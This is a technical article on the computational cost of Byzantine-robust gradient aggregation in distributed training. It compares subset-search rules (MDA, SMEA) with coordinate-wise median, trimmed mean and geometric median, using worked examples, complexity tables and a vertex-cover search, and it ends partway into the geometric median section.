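# The computational cost of robust gradient aggregation: subset search compared with median, trimmed mean and geometric median

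## Robust aggregation in distributed training and how its cost is counted

Robust gradient aggregation methods are used to train one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that define it, a little at a time to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model does on its training data. The gradient determines the direction of each change. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Training a large model on one machine would take too long, so many machines share the data and each sends back its own gradient. These gradients are usually combined by plain averaging, which is fast, but a single faulty machine can ruin the result. Some robust alternatives need little more computation than averaging. Others have running times that grow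 exponentially with the number of machines, but researchers still study them because they have strong error guarantees.

### One training step

The standard arrangement has one server and n workers, where a worker is a machine that computes a gradient on its share of the data. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, write the step much as everyone in the field does. The server broadcasts the current parameters θ to all workers. Each worker i computes a gradient g_i at θ, usually from a small random sample of its data, and sends it back. The server then averages the n vectors and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

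θ_new = θ − γ · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n) / n

The learning rate γ is a small positive number that sets the length of the move. The cycle then repeats. Each g_i has d entries, one per parameter, where d is the dimension of the problem. An aggregation rule is the function that turns the n received vectors into the single vector the server uses, and averaging is the simplest such rule.

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library of robust rules and attacks, uses three honest vectors as a demonstration: (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). Their average is (4, 5, 6). An attacker who controls a fourth worker could change the average to (−100, 0, 100) by multiplying that target by four, subtracting the three honest vectors and sending the result, (−412, −15, 382). The four vectors would then add up to (−400, 0, 400), and the server would divide by four and get the attacker's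 target.

The attack works for any n and any target. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that it defeats every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, so unequal weights don't help. To hit the target exactly, the attacker must know the other workers' vectors. An attacker who doesn't know them can still ruin the step by sending enormous numbers.

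An attack can also do harm with a shorter vector. In the ByzFL demonstration, the fourth worker flips the sign of the honest average and sends (−4, −5, −6). The plain average drops to (2, 2.5, 3), half the honest average. A server that discarded unusually long vectors would miss this one, since its length is about 8.8 and the longest honest vector has length 13.9.

### Byzantine workers and the number f

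A Byzantine worker is one that may send any vector to the server. Leslie Lamport and co-authors introduced the term "Byzantine" in 1982 for computers that fail in arbitrary ways. The usual assumptions about Byzantine workers are pessimistic. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that they have complete information about the system and the learning algorithm, and that they can collude. Most papers in this literature assume that the server is trustworthy.

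The model can apply even when nobody is malicious. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta et al., 2023) lists software and hardware bugs and poisoned data alongside hostile participants. One hardware example is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes to it 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in the training of Meta's Llama 3. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days for the largest Llama 3 model, so silent data corruption caused about six. These were counted because they stopped the run. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a worse case, in which the wrong value passes through the gradients into the parameters while the loss looks normal.

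Hostile participants become a practical concern once strangers can join a training run. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet with untrusted contributors. They still used the plain average, but first a validator scored the submissions and chose which to include, and the system scaled each contribution relative to the median length. Such screening is an alternative to the robust rules, but unlike them it needs data on which the validator can test a contribution.

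The parameter f sets the largest number of Byzantine workers that the rule has to tolerate. The actual number may be smaller or zero. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, call f a "contract" between the designer of the system and its user. If a rule's running time depends on f, the chosen value affects the time taken at every step, even when no worker is Byzantine.

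No rule can guarantee a useful result once f reaches half of n. Suppose there are four workers and f = 2, and two workers send a vector a while the other two send a different vector b. Either pair could be the honest one. The server's output must miss a or b by at least half the distance between them, and the attacker can make that distance arbitrarily large. The honest pair agrees exactly, so the error is unrelated to how much honest workers differ. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, state the general result that a robust rule requires n − 2f > 0. Some rules have stricter requirements. Krum, a distance-based rule, requires n ≥ 2f + 3, and Bulyan, which runs another robust rule repeatedly, requires n ≥ 4f + 3.

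### Two families of rules

The first family searches for a trustworthy subset. The server considers every group of n − f vectors, measures how spread out each group is, and averages the vectors in the tightest one. Minimum diameter averaging (MDA) measures spread by the largest distance between two members, and smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) by the variance in the direction where it is largest. Under MDA, at least one group contains only honest vectors, so the chosen group's diameter is no larger than that group's. The chosen group also contains at least n − 2f honest vectors, so any Byzantine vector in it must lie close to an honest one. In the sign-flipping example there are four possible trios. The honest trio has a diameter of 10.4 and every trio with the flipped vector has a diameter of at least 17.5, so MDA returns (4, 5, 6), the average of the honest vectors.

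Rules of the second family take a middle value. The coordinate-wise median outputs the median of the n numbers in each of the d coordinates. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest numbers in each coordinate and averages the rest. The geometric median works on whole vectors and outputs the point with the smallest sum of distances to all of them. Minimizing the sum of squared distances instead would give the plain average, which is not robust. On the sign-flipping example, the trimmed mean gives (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), which is better than the plain average and worse than MDA.

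That ordering does not hold for every input. If the fourth worker sends (0, 1, 2) instead, the tightest trio includes this bad vector and leaves out the honest (7, 8, 9), so MDA returns roughly (1.7, 2.7, 3.7). The trimmed mean still gives (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), which is closer to the truth. The argument for subset search concerns the worst case over all possible inputs, so a rule that needs less computation can still do better on a particular one.

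Krum falls between subset search and rules such as the median, trimmed mean and geometric median. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues considered the smallest-diameter subset, called its exponential computation time "prohibitive", and looked for a similar rule that a server could feasibly compute. Krum gives each vector a score, the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and outputs the vector with the lowest score.

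### Counting operations

Running time is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations as a function of n, f and d, written in O-notation. A running time is O(nd) if it is at most a fixed constant times nd for all large n and d. The notation shows the rate of growth but omits the constant, so rules that take 2 × nd and 50 × nd operations are both O(nd), although one takes 25 times as long as the other.

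Averaging n gradients of dimension d takes (n − 1)d additions and d divisions, which is O(nd). This is a natural baseline because any rule that reads all nd numbers the server receives needs at least on the order of nd operations. With 100 workers and a billion parameters, nd is 10¹¹. Krum compares every pair of vectors, and Blanchard and colleagues give its complexity as O(n²(d + log n)). At that size, this is about 10¹³ operations, a hundred times the baseline, ignoring constant factors.

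Subset search brings in a different sort of quantity. The number of ways to choose which f of n vectors to discard is the binomial coefficient, "n choose f":

C(n, f) = n! / (f! · (n − f)!)

where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Its growth depends on what happens to f as the pool grows:

| Workers n | Subsets if f stays at 2 | Subsets if f is 40% of n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 210 |
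| 20 | 190 | 125,970 |
| 40 | 780 | about 63 billion |

With f fixed at 2, doubling the number of workers roughly quadruples the number of subsets. With f at a fixed share of the workers, the first doubling multiplies it by 600 and the second by about 500,000. Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) state in a footnote to their paper on *Garfield*, a software library for Byzantine-resilient training, that MDA is exponential when f grows in proportion to the number of inputs and polynomial when f is constant. People who call MDA "exponential" without qualification usually mean the case where f grows in proportion, but with 20 workers and f = 2 there are only 190 subsets to check.

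Published claims fairly often blur these variables. El-Mhamdi and colleagues advertise their rule, multi-Bulyan, as O(d), "like averaging", but later in the same paper they give its complexity as O(n²d), against O(nd) for the median. Both statements are true because the first holds n fixed. With 39 workers, the most they timed, the extra factor of n over the median is 39. For other rules, the problem can be growth in d. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) discusses strong rules that repeatedly compute the directions in which the vectors vary most, which takes at least order nd² operations. This growth is not exponential, but for a billion parameters d² alone is 10¹⁸.

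The cost can also depend on whether the server can read individual updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a system that aggregates updates while keeping them private, describes both Krum and the trimmed mean as inherently quadratic in the number of clients, on the grounds that both compare all pairs of updates. That may be right for its private computation, but a server that can read the updates can compute a trimmed mean by sorting the n clients' values in each coordinate, which takes O(n log n) time per coordinate.

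### Memory and communication

Operation counts do not include the memory a server needs. A server that averages gradients can add each one to a running sum and then discard it, so it needs memory for only d numbers. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) points out that the standard definitions of Krum and the trimmed mean assume a coordinator that sees all n contributions. Holding them all at once takes memory for nd numbers. For a model of 8.6 billion parameters, the size that Avraham and colleagues trained, one gradient at four bytes per entry takes about 34 gigabytes, and a hundred take 3.4 terabytes.

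Averaging has a similar advantage on the network, because sums can be computed in pieces. Large training runs use this in a ring all-reduce, where workers pass partial sums around a ring without a central server. According to Avraham and colleagues, each worker's link carries roughly twice the volume of the gradient per step. Medians cannot be combined from partial results in this way. *Giskard* (2026), another private-aggregation system, calls the average "perfectly decomposable" and classes the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum as less suitable because they need sorting, comparison or selection.

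Communication can add more overhead than the arithmetic of aggregation. In their experiments, Guerraoui and colleagues attributed more than 75% of the overhead of Byzantine resilience to communication and only 11% to robust aggregation. A rule that needs more operations might therefore slow training very little, provided its operation count is not exponential.

### What proofs, timings and attack tests can establish

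A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, including the worst one, but it usually gives an upper bound, and the true value may be lower. Bareilles and colleagues improved the known error bounds for Krum even though earlier researchers had described their analysis as tight. Running-time bounds in O-notation also omit constant factors, which can only be found by timing an implementation.

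Timings measure the cost of one implementation on one machine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ran their rules on a single consumer graphics card, with n between 7 and 39 randomly generated vectors of up to ten million entries and f at about a quarter of n. Such timings are useful for estimating cost within that range, but of little use for predicting it with a thousand workers or a billion parameters, where the vectors may no longer fit in the card's memory.

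Attack experiments train a model while simulated Byzantine workers interfere, and record the accuracy it reaches. They can reveal effects that a bound on a single step can miss, but they cover only the attacks tested. ByzFL's "worst-case" accuracy is the lowest result over the attacks the user lists. The choice of attacks matters a lot. In one example from González and colleagues, with ten honest workers, two Byzantine workers and very uneven data, the trimmed mean did well against one attack and poorly against two others. Researchers also keep developing new attacks, which earlier tests could not have included. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) cites two, from 2019 and 2020, that were designed to get past the standard defences.

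## Why searching over subsets of workers becomes infeasible

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that MDA's error bound is within a factor of two of the best that any rule can achieve under the paper's definition. The server can get that guarantee by checking every group of n − f vectors, but the number of groups quickly becomes too large to check. Much of the computation that papers attribute to subset search is avoidable, though, and finding MDA's exact answer can be feasible at sizes where listing all the groups would take thousands of years.

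### MDA and SMEA defined

Write x_1, …, x_n for the vectors that the server receives. MDA chooses the group S of n − f vectors with the smallest diameter:

S_MDA = argmin over all S with |S| = n − f of max ‖x_i − x_j‖ for i, j in S

Here ‖x_i − x_j‖ is the ordinary distance between two vectors, and "argmin" means the group that makes the quantity smallest. The output is the average of the vectors in S_MDA. If several groups tie, the server may use any of them.

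Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, introduced SMEA, which has the same structure but a different measure of spread:

S_SMEA = argmin over all S with |S| = n − f of λ_max(C_S)

C_S = (1/(n − f)) · Σ (x_i − m_S)(x_i − m_S)ᵀ, summed over i in S

Here m_S is the group's average and C_S is its d × d covariance matrix, which describes how the group varies in every direction. The largest eigenvalue of C_S, λ_max, is the variance along the direction in which the group is most spread out.

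Five points in the plane are enough to run both rules by hand. Let A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0), C = (0, 4), D = (3, 4) and E = (9, 12), with f = 1. The first four are the corners of a rectangle, and E is far away. There are five groups of four, one for each point that the server could drop:

| Dropped point | Diameter of the rest | Largest variance in any direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13.4 (B to E) | 26.8 |
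| B | 15 (A to E) | 31.5 |
| C | 15 (A to E) | 33.8 |
| D | 15 (A to E) | 34.6 |
| E | 5 (A to D) | 4 |

Both rules drop E and return (1.5, 2), the centre of the rectangle. The plain average of all five points is (3, 4), the corner nearest to E.

### From the minimum volume ellipsoid to gradients

The idea comes from robust statistics. In 1985 Peter Rousseeuw proposed the minimum volume ellipsoid method, which finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains a set number of the data points, typically just over half, and uses its centre as the estimate of the average. Outliers have little influence because including them would make the ellipsoid larger.

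*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) credits the MDA function itself to Rousseeuw. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) says only that MDA uses the same principle. The second description is more accurate, because minimizing the volume of an ellipsoid around the group, as Rousseeuw did, would not work for gradients. A model usually has far more parameters than there are workers, so any group of n − f gradients lies in a flat slice of the d-dimensional space, much as three points in a room always lie in a plane. An ellipsoid around them can be made as thin as one likes, so every group ties at a volume of zero, but the diameter still distinguishes between groups.

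Blanchard and colleagues rejected the method of selecting the smallest-diameter group because it took too much computation. A year later, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) analysed it under the name "Brute" in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* and proved that it is resilient to Byzantine workers. With 57 workers and f = 27, they counted 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups. At a billion groups per second, the server would need over five months to check them all at every training step. Later papers called the method MDA and used fewer workers. The 2019 system by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis ran it with 20 workers, of which up to 8 could be Byzantine, giving at most 125,970 groups.

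### The cost of listing every group

*Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* (Yi, You and colleagues, 2023) gives MDA's running time as O(C(n, f) + n²d). The n²d term comes from measuring the distance between every pair of vectors, which the server does once. The C(n, f) term is the number of groups.

Counting one operation per group underestimates the work. A simple program finds the largest distance in a group by looking up all (n − f)(n − f − 1)/2 distances, which is 210 for a group of 21. Such a program's total number of operations is closer to C(n, f) · n² + n²d.

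The table below shows how long checking every group would take at two speeds. A billion groups per second is an optimistic estimate for one processor, given the lookups each group needs.

| Workers n | f | Groups C(n, f) | At a billion groups per second | At a million groups per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 | 680 | under a microsecond | under a millisecond |
| 35 | 14 | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 2.3 seconds | 39 minutes |
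| 100 | 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 17,000 years | 17 million years |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ | 2 × 10¹²³ years | 2 × 10¹²⁶ years |

These times are for a single training step. The second row matches an experiment by Yi and colleagues, who trained an image classifier for 1,500 rounds with 35 workers, 14 of them Byzantine. Listing every group in every round would have added about an hour at the faster speed and 40 days at the slower one. With 3 Byzantine workers instead of 14, each round would have had only 6,545 groups. Yi and colleagues did not include MDA among the rules they compared.

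The search takes little computation when f is small and fixed, since there are at most n^f / f! groups. For f = 2 there are always fewer than n²/2 groups, so the search adds very little to the work of measuring the distances, and MDA takes about as much computation as Krum. The search is still small for f = 3 with 17 workers training ResNet-50, an image model with about 23.5 million parameters. The distances need about 3.2 billion multiplications, while the search through all 680 groups needs about 62,000 lookups. With 35 workers and f = 14, the distances need 14 billion multiplications and the search needs nearly 490 billion lookups, so the search takes most of the computation.

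In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the overhead of an MDA-based algorithm with ten machines and f = 1. Each machine had at most ten groups to check per aggregation, so the slowdown was almost entirely due to communication.

When f is a fixed share α of the workers, the count grows roughly like 2^(H(α)·n), where

H(α) = −α · log₂ α − (1 − α) · log₂(1 − α)

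Each additional worker multiplies the number of groups by about 1.38 at α = 10%, 1.65 at 20%, and 1.96 at 40%. Faster hardware helps little with this growth. At 40%, a server a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more workers in the same time.

### Why model size is a smaller problem than it looks

SMEA's published complexity looks much worse than MDA's. Allouah and colleagues give it as O(C(n, f) · d³), because the server computes the largest eigenvalue of a d × d matrix for each group, which takes on the order of d³ operations. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023), a follow-up position paper, describes this complexity as prohibitive for models with more than ten million parameters. It also reports that the SMEA experiments were limited to seven workers and a model with 69 parameters. At ten million parameters,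 d³ is 10²¹ operations per group, and the covariance matrix alone would occupy 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

Yi and colleagues give a lower figure of C(n, f) · n²d for SMEA. It is linear in the model size d, but d is still multiplied by the number of groups, C(n, f). They state the figure as a minimum, which may hold for a program that starts afresh with each group, but a server can do better by computing the Gram matrix first. The derivation below uses only standard linear algebra and is not taken from either paper.

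The Gram matrix G is the n × n table of inner products between the received vectors, G_ij = x_i · x_j. There are n(n + 1)/2 different entries and each needs d multiplications, so the whole table costs O(n²d). All the distances that MDA needs follow from it:

‖x_i − x_j‖² = G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij

For a group S of m = n − f vectors in SMEA, let Y be the d × m matrix whose columns are the vectors minus the group's average. The group's covariance matrix is C_S = (1/m) · YYᵀ, which is d × d. Multiplying in the other order gives K_S = (1/m) · YᵀY, which is only m × m.

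The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If YᵀYv = λv for some nonzero vector v and λ ≠ 0, then multiplying both sides by Y gives YYᵀ(Yv) = λ(Yv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of YYᵀ, with eigenvector Yv. The same argument works in the other direction. The server can therefore find the largest eigenvalue from the small matrix without building the large one.

It doesn't need the original vectors for this either. The entries of YᵀY come directly from the Gram matrix:

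(YᵀY)_ij = G_ij − r_i − r_j + g

where r_i is the average of G_ik over all k in the group, and g is the average of G_jk over all j and k in the group. Each group now costs about n³ operations however large the model is, and the total is O(n²d + C(n, f) · n³).

With 35 workers, f = 14 and ten million parameters, computing the Gram matrix G takes about 6.3 billion multiplications. After that, each group takes on the order of 10⁴ operations instead of 10²¹. If the vectors are long but close together, subtracting large entries of G from each other loses precision. Subtracting one common vector from all the vectors before computing G helps, if that vector is near the honest ones.

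The number of groups is the remaining obstacle, because it nearly doubles with each additional worker when f is 40% of n. By comparison, the computation needed for the Gram matrix doubles only when the number of parameters doubles.

### The link to cliques

A better algorithm might avoid checking most of the groups, but there is a limit to how much work it can save. We can draw a graph with one vertex for each received vector, and join two vertices if their vectors are at most a distance r apart. A group has diameter at most r exactly when all its members are joined to each other, that is, when they form a clique. MDA therefore amounts to finding the smallest r at which the graph contains a clique of size n − f. In the five-point example, A, B, C and D form a clique of four once r reaches 5.

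Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is an NP-complete problem. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time on every graph unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This doesn't yet prove that MDA is hard, because the graphs that come from distances might all be easy cases.

Two closely related problems are strongly NP-hard, meaning that they stay hard even when all the numbers in the input are small. The first, 1-center clustering with outliers, is to find the smallest ball that contains n − f of the points. Shenmaier proved its hardness in *The smallest k-enclosing ball problem* (2013). According to *A branch-and-bound algorithm for the minimum radius k-enclosing ball problem* (2017), the proof turns a clique problem on a regular graph, one where every vertex has the same number of neighbours, into a ball problem. The second, 1-mean clustering with outliers,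 is to choose the n − f points with the smallest sum of squared distances to their centre. Yi and colleagues state that a similar reduction from cliques proves its hardness.

The ball problem is close to MDA but measures a radius instead of a diameter, and the 1-mean problem is close to SMEA but sums the variance over all directions instead of taking only the largest. A short construction covers both rules, though it is derived here rather than quoted from these papers.

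An algorithm that could always find the group of m vectors with the smallest diameter could also find a clique of size m in any graph that has one. To turn a graph into vectors, we give each vertex a vector with one coordinate for every pair of unjoined vertices. In that coordinate, one member of the pair has +1, the other has −1, and every other vertex has 0. We then add extra coordinates, each equal to 1 for a single vertex and 0 for the rest, until all the vectors have the same squared length N. Two joined vertices have an inner product of 0, so their vectors are √(2N) apart. Two unjoined vertices have an inner product of −1, so their vectors are √(2N + 2) apart. A group of m vectors therefore has a diameter of √(2N) if its vertices form a clique and √(2N + 2) if they don't.

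The same vectors can be used for SMEA. A clique of size m has a largest variance of N/m. If a group of size m contains a pair that is not joined, the variance along the line between those two vectors raises the largest variance to at least (N + 1)/m.

Because f must be below n/2, the clique must contain more than half of the vertices. We can ensure this by doubling the size of the graph with new vertices that are each joined to every other vertex. Any clique in the old graph can then be extended by all the new vertices, which make up half of the new graph, so the extended clique contains more than half.

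Shenmaier also notes that the ball problem is solvable in polynomial time when the dimension d is fixed. This helps little in training, where d is usually far larger than n. But n points never span more than n − 1 dimensions, so once a model has n − 1 parameters, adding more doesn't make the search harder.

NP-hardness concerns worst-case inputs. An actual training step may not produce a hard instance, because the honest gradients come from data and the attacker controls only f of the vectors. Still, unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out an exact method that runs in polynomial time on every input, which is one reason researchers have looked for polynomial-time approximations.

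### An exact search that skips most groups

Even in the worst case, MDA needs much less computation than C(n, f) suggests. Considering the pairs of gradients that are too far apart, instead of those that are close together, shows this. This argument is also derived from MDA's definition, not taken from the aggregation literature.

For a fixed distance r, two vectors form a distant pair if they are more than r apart. MDA can reach a diameter of r or less if dropping at most f vectors leaves no distant pair. If each vector is a vertex of a graph and an edge joins every distant pair, the dropped vectors must form a set of at most f vertices that touches every edge. Finding such a set is the vertex cover problem, which *Faster Parameterized Algorithms using Linear Programming* (2012) defines in the same way, with k in place of f.

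A simple search works as follows:

1. Pick any distant pair that remains. At least one of its two members has to go.
2. Try dropping one of them and continue from there. If that fails, go back and drop the other one instead.
3. Stop with success if no distant pair remains. Give up on a branch if f vectors are gone and a distant pair is still there.

Each choice has two options, and no branch contains more than f choices, so there are at most 2^f branches. The number of workers affects the work done along each branch but no longer appears in the exponent.

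To find the smallest possible r, the server sorts the n(n − 1)/2 distances and runs a binary search, halving the list with each test. With 35 workers there are 595 distances, so ten tests are enough. If the search drops fewer than f vectors, the server can drop a few more at random, since removing vectors never increases the diameter.

In the five-point example, six pairs are farther apart than r = 4: A–D, B–C and the four pairs that include E. Dropping one point cannot remove them all. At r = 5, only the pairs with E remain, and dropping E removes them. The smallest diameter is therefore 5, as in the table.

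With 35 workers and f = 14, the search runs ten tests of at most 16,384 branches each, or about 164,000 branches in total. Full enumeration would check 2.3 billion groups, about 14,000 times as many. With 100 workers and f = 20, the search has under 14 million branches. At a million branches per second, it would finish in about 14 seconds, while listing every group at the same rate would take 17 million years.

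The server can reduce the work further by dropping every vector that belongs to more than f distant pairs. Keeping such a vector would mean dropping all its partners, and the server can drop at most f vectors. This rule removes crude attacks without any branching, because a Byzantine vector that is far from every honest one has at least n − f distant partners, and n − f is larger than f. The search takes long only when Byzantine vectors lie among the honest ones.

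The search also shrinks because some choices remove several vectors at once. If a vector has at least three distant partners, the server either drops it, using one of the f removals, or keeps it and must drop all its partners, using at least three. The number of branches, T(f), therefore satisfies T(f) = T(f − 1) + T(f − 3), which grows like 1.466^f. Once no vector has three distant partners left, the remaining graph consists of chains and loops, which are easy to solve. For f = 20, this lowers the exponential factor from about a million to about 2,100.

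Algorithm designers have refined this kind of case analysis extensively. A bound of 1.2738^k from 2010 stood for more than a decade, until *A faster algorithm for Vertex Cover parameterized by solution size* (Harris and Narayanaswamy, 2022) lowered it to 1.25284^k. *A Faster Randomized Algorithm for Vertex Cover* (Clinch, Gaspers and colleagues, 2025) reached 1.25281^k with computer-generated branching rules. Even at k = 100, that last improvement lowers the bound by only about a quarter of a percent. The 2025 algorithm is also randomized and can miss a solution that exists, although repeated runs make this unlikely.

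| Workers n | f | Groups C(n, f) | 2^f | 1.2528^f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 | 680 | 8 | 2 |
| 35 | 14 | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 16,384 | 23 |
| 100 | 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 91 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10⁹ |

The last column shows how the published bound grows, not how many steps a program would take. The bounds omit factors polynomial in the size of the graph, and the more elaborate algorithms do more work at each step. For 1,000 workers with f = 100, the simple search is infeasible, and even the best bound comes to about 10¹¹ steps over all the thresholds, before the omitted factors. At a million steps per second, that is more than a day for one training step.

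Actual instances often take much less time to solve than the worst-case bounds allow. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms in Analysis of Heuristics for Extracting Networks in Linear Programs* (2009) puts the practical limit at a k of several hundred, whereas plain enumeration is already far too slow at k = 10. Since 1.2738^200 is about 10²¹, the higher limit is only achievable on inputs well short of the worst case. *Faster Vertex Cover Algorithms on GPUs with Component-Aware Parallel Branching* (2025) times an exact solver on graphics cards, with k set to the smallest possible cover size, one below it and one above it. The case one below is the relevant one for MDA's binary search, because the server can stop as soon as it finds a cover but has to exhaust every branch to establish that there is none. Gradients under attack may produce graphs quite unlike those in the benchmarks, so the timings don't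 carry over directly.

The method's cost still grows exponentially when f is a fixed share of the pool. At f = 40% of n, each additional worker multiplies 2^f by about 1.32 and the number of groups by 1.96. The best published bound lowers the first factor to about 1.09. At that rate the search would still become infeasible with many thousands of workers, but the limit is well beyond the few dozen at which full enumeration fails.

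SMEA doesn't benefit in the same way, because one distant pair is enough to rule out a group by its diameter, but the largest variance depends on the whole group and can be large even when no two of its vectors are especially far apart. The server can still save some work by building groups one vector at a time. Adding a vector never reduces the sum of squared deviations in any direction, so the server can abandon a partial group as soon as its largest such sum exceeds that of the best complete group found so far. This could shorten the search a great deal when the Byzantine vectors are obvious outliers, but it gives no worst-case guarantee like 2^f.

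## The cost of coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and geometric median

The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median don't compare groups of workers, so their running times have no exponential term. The two coordinate-wise rules take as many operations as averaging, up to a factor of log n. The geometric median takes several passes over the same vectors, and the number of passes depends on where the server starts and how far away the Byzantine vectors are.

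We can illustrate what each rule returns with the five points from the MDA example: A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0), C = (0, 4), D = (3, 4) and the outlier E = (9, 12), with f = 1.

| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest average (1.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (3, 4) | 2.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 4) | 2.5 |
| Geometric median | (2.29, 3.29) | 1.5 |
| Trimmed mean | (2, 2.67) | 0.8 |
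| MDA | (1.5, 2) | 0 |

The median matches the plain average here only by coincidence. If E moves to (900, 1200), the average changes to (181.2, 241.6), while the median and the trimmed mean do not change and the geometric median moves by less than 0.01.

### Coordinate-wise median

In symbols, coordinate j of the output is:

output_j = median(x_1j, x_2j, …, x_nj)

In the example, the sorted first coordinates are 0, 0, 3, 3, 9 and the sorted second coordinates are 0, 0, 4, 4, 12, so the output is (3, 4).

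*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) gives two ways to compute the coordinate-wise median. Sorting each coordinate takes O(nd log n) operations. A selection algorithm finds the middle value without sorting the others, and takes O(nd) operations on average. The best-known selection algorithm, quickselect, picks one value as a pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger values, and continues with whichever part contains the middle position. An unlucky series of pivots can remove only one value at a time, which takes O(n²) operations per coordinate. Picking pivots at random prevents an attacker from arranging this. The paper attributes the O(n²) worst case to a 1973 algorithm by Manuel Blum and co-authors, but that algorithm is linear even in the worst case.

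With few workers, the choice between sorting and quickselect hardly matters. Sorting 20 values takes at least 61 comparisons on average, and finding their median by quickselect with random pivots takes about 48. With 1,000 values, sorting takes at least about 8,500 and quickselect about 3,300.

### Trimmed mean

The trimmed mean averages the middle n − 2f values in each coordinate:

output_j = (sum of the middle n − 2f values of x_1j, …, x_nj) / (n − 2f)

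In the example, the trimmed mean keeps 0, 3 and 3 in the first coordinate and 0, 4 and 4 in the second, which gives (2, 2.67). Yin and colleagues define the rule with a fraction β instead of the count f, and the server drops that fraction of the values at each end. Someone has to choose f or β in advance, whereas the median needs no such setting. When n is odd and f is as large as possible, only one value remains in each coordinate, so the trimmed mean equals the median.

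Computing the trimmed mean takes time of the same order as computing the median. The server can run selection twice to find the two cut-off values and then add up the values between them, without sorting.

When f is small, the server can also process the vectors one at a time. For each coordinate, it stores the f smallest and f largest values so far, together with a running sum of the rest. Each new value is either added to the sum or replaces a stored value, which is added to the sum instead. With f = 2, the server stores five numbers per coordinate, regardless of the number of workers.

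Xie and colleagues propose a related rule, "mean around median", which averages the n − f values nearest to the median in each coordinate. It takes O(nd) more operations than the median. On the five points, it drops 9 and 12 and returns (1.5, 2), the same result as MDA.

### Splitting the work across processors

Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean compute each coordinate independently. A server can therefore split the vectors into blocks of coordinates, process each block on a different processor and join the results, without the processors communicating in between. In the CPU version of Garfield, the library by Guerraoui and colleagues, each core takes a contiguous block and calls a standard C++ selection function on every coordinate.

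Graphics cards (GPUs) have far more parallel threads, but selection runs inefficiently on them. A GPU runs threads in groups, for example of 32, that execute the same instruction together. Quickselect and similar algorithms consist largely of branches, where the next instruction depends on a comparison. Because different coordinates hold different numbers, threads in the same group constantly take different branches. The group then has to run both branches, and each thread sits idle during the one it didn't take.

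Guerraoui and colleagues avoid most of the branching by building their GPU median around a routine that puts three values in order using arithmetic alone. For values v_0, v_1 and v_2, the routine makes three comparisons and records each as 1 if true and 0 if false:

c_0 = (v_0 > v_1), c_1 = (v_0 > v_2), c_2 = (v_1 > v_2)

It then calculates the positions of the smallest and largest values, rounding down:

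smallest = (1 + c_0 + 2c_1 + c_2 − (c_1 ⊕ c_2)) / 2

largest = (4 − c_0 − 2c_1 − c_2 + (c_0 ⊕ c_1)) / 2

The operator ⊕ gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The position of the middle value is 3 minus the positions of the smallest and largest values. For the values 5, 1 and 3, the comparisons are 1, 1 and 0. The smallest value is at position 1 (3/2 rounded down) and the largest is at position 0 (1/2 rounded down), so the middle value, 3, is at position 2. Every thread executes the same instructions whatever its values are.

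The tradeoff is a higher worst-case complexity. Guerraoui and colleagues give the complexity of their GPU median as O(nd) at best and O(n²d) at worst, so although the median can be computed in O(nd), not every implementation guarantees that bound.

### Geometric median

The geometric median minimizes the sum of distances to the received vectors:

z = argmin over all z of ‖z − x_1‖ + ‖z − x_2‖ + … + ‖z − x_n‖

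The geometric median of three points can be found with ruler and compass, but *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots exists for five points. A server therefore has to approximate the geometric median step by step.

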